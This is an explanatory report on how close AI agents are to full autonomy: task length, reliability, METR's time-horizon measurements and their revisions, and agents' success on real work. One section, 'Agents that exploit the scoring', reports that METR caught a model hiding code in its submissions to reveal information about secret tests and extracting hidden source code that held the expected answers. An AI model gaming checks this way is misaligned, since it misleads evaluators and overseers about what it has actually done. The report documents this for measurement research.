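# When AI systems might run experiments and act in the world on their own, and how their stated limits have been overtaken

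## What would count as an AI system with full agency?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses the next. Companies already sell agents that write software, search the web and operate a computer's mouse and keyboard, and some laboratories have connected them to chemical reactors and microscopes. A system with full agency could also pursue a goal over weeks, choosing steps, running experiments, acting through instruments or machines and recovering from failure without step-by-step human direction. Researchers disagree about how close current systems are to this, partly because they define "agent" and "autonomous" differently.

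Agency here means what a system can do, and it does not imply consciousness. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) also does not require human-like mental states for agency. It gives the example of a robot that finds its way around a room without holding anything like a person's beliefs about the room.

### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It writes one fragment at a time, adding each to its input before producing the next. Further training makes it good at answering questions and following instructions, but on its own it only returns text. If a chemist asks how to improve a reaction's yield (the amount of product as a percentage of the maximum possible from the starting materials), the model can suggest more heat or a different catalyst,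 but it cannot make either change itself.

Surrounding software turns the model into an agent. This software tells the model which tools are available (a search engine, a program that runs code, a connection to a pump) and checks the model's output for requests to use them. It carries out each request, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. For example, the model might request a run at 40 °C, receive a yield of 31%, and then request a run at 60 °C. The cycle repeats until the model signals that the job is finished or the software reaches a limit on time or cost. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so longer jobs also need memory, usually files or a database that the agent can write to and read later. Somebody also has to decide which accounts, machines and budgets the agent may use.

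Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call this surrounding software the harness. They argue that any reported result should be attributed to the whole configuration of model, harness, environment and the person or institution that delegates the work. Their evidence includes SWE-agent, a coding system whose designers showed that a better set of commands could change an agent's performance even when the model stayed the same. A claim that a model can run a laboratory is therefore incomplete without details of the software and instruments involved.

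Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that there is no standard definition of an agent. They quote OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's, "systems where LLMs [large language models] dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A fixed script that runs the same reaction all night arguably meets OpenAI's definition, but it doesn't meet Anthropic's, because no model is choosing the steps.

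### Improving a reaction, step by step

*La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case close to the reaction-yield request. An agent called Óptima controlled a flow reactor, in which pumps push chemicals through a lamp-lit channel. Over five days and 23 experiments, it raised the yield from 30% to 59%. Going through the work stage by stage shows what full agency would involve and where people were still present.

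Planning means deciding what to vary and what to try first. The operator supplied files listing the available chemicals and the ranges to search. Óptima turned these into seven variables, including the catalyst, the light intensity and the mixture's time in the reactor, and chose six deliberately varied experiments to start with. For most later choices it used Bayesian optimisation, an established statistical method that fits a model to the results so far and proposes the most promising or informative next test. A person can intervene at this stage by vetoing the plan, and in this campaign a person had also set the search limits in advance.

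The campaign did not involve ordering materials, since it started from a list of chemicals already on hand. An agent with full agency would have to notice that a catalyst was running low, find a supplier and pay, which takes authority as well as skill. Zhu and Cai observe that an instruction like "run the experiment" does not specify chemical quantities, and they want software to enforce explicit limits on what an agent may spend and do. A laboratory might well require a human to sign orders for hazardous chemicals long after agents could handle the paperwork.

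Then the agent has to operate the instruments. The operator's notes for the reactor gave a light range of 0 to 100%, but the installed lamp could only be set in steps of 25%. Óptima checked the reactor's reported capabilities and used those steps. It also wrote out its proposed commands for the operator to inspect before it sent any to the hardware. Separate, ordinary software between the agent and the reactor rejected invalid requests and would not start until an on-site technician had certified the layout of the vials.

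Results arrived roughly once an hour, including overnight, and the agent, Óptima, had to read them and revise the plan. At first the operator wanted greener conditions as well as a high yield, and Óptima devised its own score for greenness. After 20 experiments the best yield was 48.5%. It was the operator who then narrowed the goal to yield alone. Óptima used the earlier results to set up a new search, and the next experiment gave 58.8%.

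Noticing a faulty sensor is harder. An example comes from another campaign by Möller and colleagues, which used a machine that photographs droplets and measures the angle at which they meet a surface. Two measurements failed, and Óptima's program recorded each as 180°, the worst possible value, which steered the search away from mixtures that were in fact among the best. When Óptima reviewed the results, it worked out that failed measurements should count as missing data. It proposed a corrected search that reused all 18 valid results, and the operator approved it. But Óptima did not diagnose the physical fault. A human experimentalist found that a backlight had shifted slightly, and nobody told Óptima during the campaign.

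Those failures were easy to notice because the machine returned no value. Zhu and Cai mention a worse possibility, that a sensor keeps giving plausible numbers after a calibration fault. If a drifting instrument reports a yield of 59% when the true yield is 45%, the error will mislead the search. To catch it, an agent would need to repeat an old experiment or check the product on a second instrument, as a careful chemist does, before anything had obviously gone wrong.

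### The separate dimensions of autonomy

The reaction example mixes several things that people call autonomy. It helps to separate at least six: the task's length, the agent's reliability, how well specified the task is, who chooses the goal, how much the system can do physically, and how much a person supervises it.

Researchers usually measure a task's length by how long it would take a human expert. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a given rate. Calendar time can mislead. Óptima's campaign lasted five days, but a conventional program ran the repetitive loop and called the language model only when something needed judgement. Reliability matters more as tasks get longer. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time but cannot recover from mistakes finishes a 50-step task about 60% of the time, which is why the definition of full agency should include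 recovery from failure.

OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes a more open-ended task than raising the yield of a given reaction. OpenAI and the company Molecule.one asked the model GPT-5.4 to improve one of several important classes of reaction. The model chose a difficult group of starting materials and suggested an additive that raised the mean yield from 16.6% to 25.2%. The project took three months and 10,080 reactions. It was much larger and more open-ended than Óptima's campaign, but people made more of the scientific decisions. Chemists chose four proposals for testing, removed a solvent they thought might react with other ingredients, helped prepare the reagents and repeated key reactions by hand. OpenAI calls the workflow near-autonomous because of this human involvement.

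*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) offers a scale from 0 to 5 for who chooses the goal. At level 3, a system selects and runs experiments within a question and a set of options that people have fixed, which seems a fair description of Óptima. At level 4, people set only a broad domain, high-level goals, resources and limits, and the system works out the subsidiary questions. At level 5, the system decides for itself which scientific problems matter. Full agency, as defined above, is closest to level 4, because a person can set the goal but the system chooses the steps. King judges that humans usually choose the domains in which present systems work, and largely settle the instruments and permitted actions beforehand.

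AI systems also differ in how much they can do in the physical world. An agent can simulate a chemical reaction, write instructions for a technician to run it, or control a pump directly. Only the last lets it act on matter without a person carrying out the step. Even then, it may control only that one machine, so it could set the flow rate but not replace a cracked tube.

Supervision is the dimension people most often confuse with ability. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) lists arrangements in which a human approves each action, a human may veto an action, or the system acts and informs the human afterwards. A laboratory could run the same agent under any of the three. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, which developers can vary while the model's capability stays constant. A requirement that a technician certify the vials may therefore reflect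 a safety rule, and is weak evidence that the agent would have failed alone. It is just as easy to mistake a lack of supervision for ability, since a machine that runs unattended around the clock may be repeating a fixed procedure.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use a shorter list of four dimensions and rate real systems on each from 0 to 5. They define efficacy, one of the four, as how much a system can change its surroundings and how consequential those surroundings are. The systems are now old, but the unevenness of their ratings still matters.

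| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with tools) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo (self-driving car) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The Waymo car scores highest on autonomy and physical effect, but it can only drive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do a much wider range of tasks, but acted mostly through people and software. Averaging the four columns would hide these differences, which a laboratory needs to know before it lets an AI system run its reactor.

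### Three milestones that forecasters use

Forecasts of AI progress rarely predict when AI systems will have full agency. The best-defined milestones come from the AI Futures Project, which models the pace of AI development, but none of them is full agency.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder, in substance, as an AI for which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets a stricter test, in which the company's work must go as fast with AI and no human coders as it would with human coders and no AI. A Superhuman AI Researcher can do all of AI research and development by itself. It must meet the coding standard and also match the top human researcher in research taste, which is skill at choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing.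 A Top-Expert-Dominating AI equals or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of cognitive work. It must be able to fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

All three milestones concern cognitive work, which a person could do at a desk. An Automated Coder could write the software that controls the reactor. A Superhuman AI Researcher would excel at choosing AI experiments, which run on computers. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI could plan the chemistry and interpret the measurements as well as the best chemist, and still be unable to load a vial or clear a blocked tube. It might pay a contract laboratory to do the handling. How soon it could do without the laboratory's staff depends on robots and equipment, which the definitions leave out.

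A system could also have full agency without reaching the milestones. An unexceptional chemist can spend a month improving a reaction, ordering supplies and dealing with a faulty sensor along the way. A system that did the same would have full agency in that line of work, even if it fell far short of top experts in most others.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), an older and vaguer target, has a similar gap. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define AGI as performing most economically valuable work at or above human level, which they say emphasises measurable task performance over autonomous pursuit of goals. They find that differing definitions explain some, but not all, of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive. Definitions can make a very large difference. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date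 for automating all human labour was 69 years later than the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task.

### Benchmarks, saturation and goalposts

Most of the evidence about what AI systems can do comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often become saturated within two years of release, meaning that the leading systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them.

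A goalpost is a test or stated limit meant to mark what AI systems cannot yet do. Some goalposts are benchmarks. Others are plain assertions, which are often hard to score because they do not specify a dimension. For example, a high mark in a chemistry exam would refute one reading of "AI cannot do chemistry", and a 59% yield from a reactor that people had stocked and certified would refute another. To refute a third, an agent would have to run the reactor for a month, buy its own supplies and find the shifted backlight itself.

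## How is the length of task an agent can complete measured?

Task length is the dimension of autonomy with the most developed measurement. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced the time horizon in March 2025 and has since estimated it for many of the leading models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) focuses on length because agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with the skill or knowledge needed for any single step. Hours of human work are also easier to picture than a benchmark percentage, and they have no maximum. METR has still reached a practical limit, because it needs tasks long enough to test the strongest agents.

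### Choosing the tasks and timing people

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, gives examples that include looking up a fact on Google, writing a function and training a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories). Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the answer.

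METR wants every task to be one coherent piece of work that is hard to split among several people. A thousand one-hour maths problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another problem and choosing the next step requires remembering what has already been tried.

To find out how long a task takes, METR hires professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. These professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. About four people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people took one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks, for instance because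 too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

These timings can be too long or too short. The hired professionals start each task without prior context, so they probably take longer than someone who does similar work every day. METR's page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. Leaving out failed attempts makes the timings too short, since the people who gave up or got the answer wrong would presumably have needed more time. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for these failures raises the models' horizons by 28–47%.

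### Running the agents and fitting the curve

METR first tries a model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a harness (the software around the model). It then starts six independent runs of every task in the main suite, each with a limit on time and on the amount of text the model may process. The whole batch should take about a day, but crashes and faulty tasks stretch the work to at least a week or two. Reviewers check suspicious runs, and every run is scored as a success or a failure.

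Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer. METR summarises the decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones. If a task takes a person t minutes and the agent's probability of success is p(t), the curve has the form

ln[p(t) / (1 − p(t))] = α − β log₂ t

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, which is 0 at a 50% chance (even odds) and about 1.39 at an 80% chance (odds of 4 to 1). On the right, log₂ t goes up by one whenever the task doubles in length, so the step from one minute to two counts the same as the step from four hours to eight. α reflects the agent's general ability, and β is how much its log-odds fall with each doubling. METR picks the α and β that best match the agent's own successes and failures, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones.

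To get the time horizon h(q) for a success rate q, METR finds the task length at which the curve passes through q:

log₂ h(q) = [α − ln(q / (1 − q))] / β

At 50% the logarithm of the odds is zero, so log₂ h = α / β. The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, because agents do better on shorter tasks.

### GPT-5 as a worked example

By METR's figures, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Both figures appear in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the discussion forum LessWrong (tdo, 2025), and are enough to recover the curve of success rate against task length.

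Going from 25 to 137 minutes takes log₂(137 / 25), or about 2.45, doublings, and the log-odds of success fall from 1.39 to 0 over that range. The slope β is therefore 1.39 / 2.45, or roughly 0.57 per doubling, so each doubling of the task's length cuts the odds of success by a bit over 40%. The curve predicts a 36% success rate at twice the 50% horizon, about four and a half hours, and 26% for an eight-hour task.

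The same curve puts the horizon for 99% reliability at around 30 seconds. Odds of 99 to 1 have a natural logarithm of 4.60, which corresponds to about 8.1 doublings below 137 minutes.

METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more tasks, including very short ones, which are harder to design and to time people on. The result would also depend heavily on the choice of method and on any broken tasks. For example, if 2% of the tasks had a scoring fault, even a perfect agent could not reach a 99% success rate. METR expects the true horizon at higher reliability to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, but has not measured this.

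The same calculation for a newer model shows how unreliable the 30-second figure is. METR's first estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. These give a slope of about 0.37 and a 99% horizon of 9 seconds, which would make Opus 4.6 less dependable than GPT-5 on trivial tasks despite its much longer horizons at both published rates. More likely, the curve doesn't hold that far from the data. On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting, and two days later its researcher Ajeya Cotra gave the 50% horizon as about 12 hours.

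A variant of the method avoids this oddity by using the same slope for all models, so a model with a longer horizon at a 50% success rate also has a longer horizon at every other success rate. Nguyen and Fithian found that a shared slope beat separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures of how well the curves predict results on tasks not used to fit them.

A 50% success rate is also an average across tasks, and the agent's chance of completing any particular task can be far from 50%. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would help only with the mixed group. Someone who knew which tasks belonged to which group could get far more out of the agent than the 50% figure suggests, but the horizon doesn't show which tasks are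 which.

### What the number does not mean

In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to work that takes a person two hours, not to how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, mostly because they take fewer actions. They often write the code in one go and have less to look up.

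The horizon also doesn't measure how much of a job an AI system can do. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to how people share METR's chart while hinting, or openly claiming, that AI systems may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR rejects that reading too. It says an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs, partly because the human times come from people who lack the background an employee has. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and have results that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score.

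Most of the tasks come from three fields. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons differed in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A two-hour horizon on this suite is therefore weak evidence about whether an agent could complete a two-hour job at a laboratory bench.

### From a seven-month doubling to version 1.1

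METR derives the doubling time in a separate step. It takes the models that had the longest horizon when they were released, plots each horizon on a logarithmic scale against the release date, and fits a straight line. Release dates aren't used to estimate the horizons, so the method doesn't force the points to line up. In March 2025 they lined up well, with the longest horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019. An exponential trend fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. METR also considered an S-shaped trend, which would eventually level off, but it saw no sign of slowing and judged that the early part of such a curve can't show where it would level off.

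By late 2025 the best models could complete most of the tasks in the suite, and critics asked how much a few tasks could change the result. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, so one or two extra successes could significantly lengthen a model's horizon. Most of those 14 tasks involved cybersecurity or machine learning, which AI companies train their models to do.

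METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because instructions were confusing or scoring was faulty or too easy for agents to exploit. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The table gives the old and new 50% horizons for five models, in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

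| Model | Original suite | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

METR's estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, although the model had not changed. Estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which made the trend steeper. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which raises growth over a year from 4.6-fold to almost sevenfold. For models since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR reused its earlier estimates for the oldest models instead of retesting them.

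METR acknowledges that the trend is "somewhat sensitive to task composition". It had no rigid rule for choosing the new tasks and thinks they probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty than the old ones. METR judged the better suite worth a slight change in what the number measures. Having more long tasks reduces the effect of a single lucky success, but it doesn't address the complaint about training, since the new tasks come from the same collection as many of the old ones.

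At the same time, METR switched to different software for running the tests, which let it check how much the software affects the results. On the original tasks, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes with the old software to 78 with the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. These differences lie within the confidence intervals, and METR attributes only a small share of the revisions to the software.

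### Wide intervals and the 16-hour limit

The intervals come from bootstrapping, a way of estimating how much a result depends on the particular sample. A computer draws a new set of task families, tasks and runs at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and fits the curve again. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. For Claude Opus 4.5 on the original suite, the interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR insists that readers take these error bars literally. If the draw contains few hard tasks, the same model looks several times more capable.

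Version 1.1 narrowed that interval but added few new human timings. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, one fewer than in the smaller suite, and used estimates for the other 26. The lengths of the longest tasks are therefore the least certain, and the newest models' horizons depend most on those tasks.

Within weeks the models had caught up again. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, and calls the suite nearly saturated. The interval is wide because, to place the 50% point, METR needs both tasks that the agent usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. Once an agent completes most of the longest tasks too, the curve crosses 50% beyond the data, and a few more or fewer failures can move the crossing by days.

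METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, and that METR needed to build new ones. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. A month earlier, Lee (2026) had warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. This limit came from METR's supply of tasks and is not evidence that the models had stopped improving.

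### Agents that exploit the scoring

An automatic scorer can also give credit for work that an agent has not done. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported a higher rate of detected cheating for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had run on the same harness. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

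METR looks for runs in which a model cheated using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several reviewers then decide how to score the runs that stand out. This did not settle the time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR said depended heavily on how it detected and treated the cheating. Counting the runs as successes would credit the model with work it had avoided, but counting them as failures might understate its ability, since it might still have been able to solve the tasks honestly. METR also says that the prompts in the harness may influence how often a model cheats, so some of the difference between models could come from the test set-up.

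### Does a doubling always mean the same amount of progress?

The method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs for it. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by replacing log₂ t in the formula with a flexible function f(log₂ t) that can be steep in some places and flat in others. They estimated one function for 26 AI systems together, so it converts human time to AI difficulty for all of them.

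The result is close to a straight line over most of the range, but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for these systems than one that takes a few minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The leading horizon rose through that flat stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so some of the rapid growth in those years probably reflects a smaller gain in ability than the chart suggests. Later horizons lie on the steeper part of the curve, so growth since then isn't exaggerated in this way. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and their alternative estimates still use METR's tasks and human times.

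ErnestScribbler's reanalysis examined the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in these times widened the models' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time still changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is mostly because, if every task really took twice as long as METR believed, every horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same.

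An error that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler suspects METR may have used stronger professionals on the harder tasks and has asked for the data to check. If so, the long tasks would take an ordinary professional longer than METR's figures indicate, and the true trend would be faster than the published one. For now, the speed of the trend looks more reliable than any single model's horizon, though the move to version 1.1 showed that changing the tasks can shift the doubling time by a fifth.

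### The update of November 2026

METR returned to the problem of long tasks on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". It covers public models and the abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. METR also added more open-ended tasks, including some that depend on judgement, where the models did worse.

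Press accounts put the strongest models well beyond the old 16-hour limit. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the technology publication The Information for the claim that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. That would be around 40 hours, or eleven times GPT-5's horizon on version 1.1, but Faisal gives no success rate or confidence interval.

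The same account puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase per year. That is about 110 days, between version 1.1's estimates of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. On these figures, the fast growth of recent years has continued, with no clear sign of further acceleration.

The new estimates depend on less reliable human times, however, since Faisal reports that most of the completion times in the new suite are themselves estimates. Measured times are hard to get for long tasks, since having four people attempt one 40-hour task would take 160 hours of expert work, and some of them would probably fail. If the new suite had a systematic timing error as large as the one in ErnestScribbler's test, a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, that range corresponds to more than eight months of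 progress.

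## How dependable are agents in real work?

An agent fails half the time on tasks at its 50% time horizon, so few laboratories would leave it running unattended overnight. Longer tasks are harder to complete reliably because there are more steps to get right. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. When p is 99%, the agent completes 10 steps 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time and 1,000 steps almost never. To complete 1,000 steps 37% of the time, it would have to get each one right 99.9% of the time.

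### The half-life of an agent

Counting steps is a little arbitrary, because anyone can divide the same task into ten steps or a thousand. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, gets round this by working with human time. Ord's model assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, however much of the task it has already done. Success then decays like a radioactive isotope, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. For a half-life of h, the chance of completing a task of length t is

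S(t) = 2^(−t / h)

The longest task that the agent can complete with probability q is then h × ln q / ln 0.5. For 80% this comes to 0.32h, so an agent with a three-hour 50% horizon should have an 80% horizon of about an hour. The table applies the formula to GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes. The last column gives Ord's rough estimate of how long each stricter horizon will take to reach today's 50% horizon, if horizons double every seven months.

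| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Predicted for GPT-5 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 44 minutes | 1 year |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 21 minutes | 2 years |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 2 minutes | 4 years |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 12 seconds | 6 years |

If horizons double every 3.6 months, as recent estimates suggest, the delay for 99% shrinks to about 22 months.

Under the model, an agent that can do one day's work also can't be relied on to do two. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both days'.

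When Ord wrote, the best agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The constant-failure-rate model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for it, close to the 15 METR had measured, given the noise. The model's predictions are less accurate for later agents. It predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes for GPT-5, where METR found 25 minutes, and 4 hours 40 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, where METR first found 1 hour 3 minutes. These later agents do better on long tasks and worse on short ones than they would if their failure rate were constant.

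### Recovery, and tasks of unequal difficulty

A constant failure rate makes most sense if the first failed step ends the attempt. But agents can run tests, read error messages and go back to fix mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting error, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. If the agent also gets better at repairs as it learns about the project, its failure rate falls during the task and the half-life model no longer holds. A hidden early mistake that causes later ones would instead make the rate rise.

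People don't seem to fit the model either. In METR's data, they completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but they managed more than 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, but also notes that the data mix people of different ability, and the strongest would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

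Ord no longer assumes that AI agents fail at a constant rate. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes Ord's 2026 conclusion that their failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on", but shows that horizon curves can't establish this. Such a decline would be encouraging for anyone who wants to leave an agent running, because the later hours would be safer.

However, tasks of the same length may not be equally hard. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on half of its tasks and ten hours on the rest. On one-hour tasks, it succeeds at 2% of the hard ones and 93% of the easy ones, or 47% overall. On two-hour tasks, it still succeeds 44% of the time, because nearly all of its successes at one hour were already on easy tasks. The combined curve makes the risk of failure appear to fall during a task, even though it is constant in every one. By Zhao's rule, once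 the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the curve is compatible with a falling, constant or rising risk within tasks. GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 both meet that condition.

Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that when METR ran an agent several times on the same task, all the runs had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Much of an agent's unreliability therefore comes from tasks it nearly always fails, and less from random slips.

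Zhao also ran four experiments on two open-weight models, using a task in which a program could check every step. Asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Much of the effect came from the longer lists the models had to read. The task was artificial and the models were not the strongest available, but the results suggest that a long job can make even its easy opening steps harder. If so, multiplying success rates measured on short tasks would overestimate success on long ones.

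### The jobs OpenAI's researchers hand over

If an agent's failures cluster in particular tasks, knowing which tasks to give it matters more than knowing its average success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) examines how the company's own researchers use coding agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human intervention in October completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

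The tasks are jobs that members of OpenAI's research organisation, including managers and infrastructure engineers, chose to give to an agent, rather than a designed test or a random sample. *The view inside OpenAI*, an earlier instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) from September, describes how the company judged them. An AI agent classified each outcome where it could find evidence of what had happened, and OpenAI excluded the uncertain cases. The task lengths are estimates of how long a person would need, not measured times. OpenAI revised the method before the November comparison.

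OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise since March doesn't measure the agents' improvement alone. The rise could understate that improvement if researchers have grown more ambitious and hand over harder work, or overstate it if they have learned what agents are good at and avoid tasks likely to fail.

The word "unaided" matters here because, in the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. An intervention doesn't prove that the agent would have failed, since a researcher might step in after changing their mind about what they want. But an agent that needs correcting partway through a task can't be relied on to work overnight without supervision.

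Success also varied widely with the type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, and on 25% of tasks writing serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, calls the second result a 75% failure rate, which overstates the failures because that 75% includes tasks that an agent finished with help. The 79% doesn't show how many real faults the agents missed, since an agent that reports no problem will usually be right if most training runs are healthy.

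One plausible reason for the spread is that serving code has to meet many requirements at once, some of them unwritten. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, similarly reports in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) that models have trouble inferring what a user wants, respecting unstated constraints and foreseeing the long-term effects of a change. Its benchmark scores code against the standards that a project's maintainers would apply before accepting it, and gives zero to any solution that fails an essential requirement. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score in October, at 45.5%, down from 54.6% on an earlier version with smaller tasks and looser standards. Google's Gemini 4 Argon dropped further, from 47.5% to 26.3%, which widened the gap between the two models from seven points to 19.

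### Whole freelance projects

Agents have had the most practice in software. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests them on a much wider range of paid work, including architecture, video animation and game development. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for money, half of which took more than about 11 hours. The agent receives the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Human evaluators then compare the result with the freelancer's and count it as a success only if a reasonable client would find it at least as good.

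In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Many failures were basic, such as videos that stopped early or files that would not open. Thirteen months later Anthropic, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

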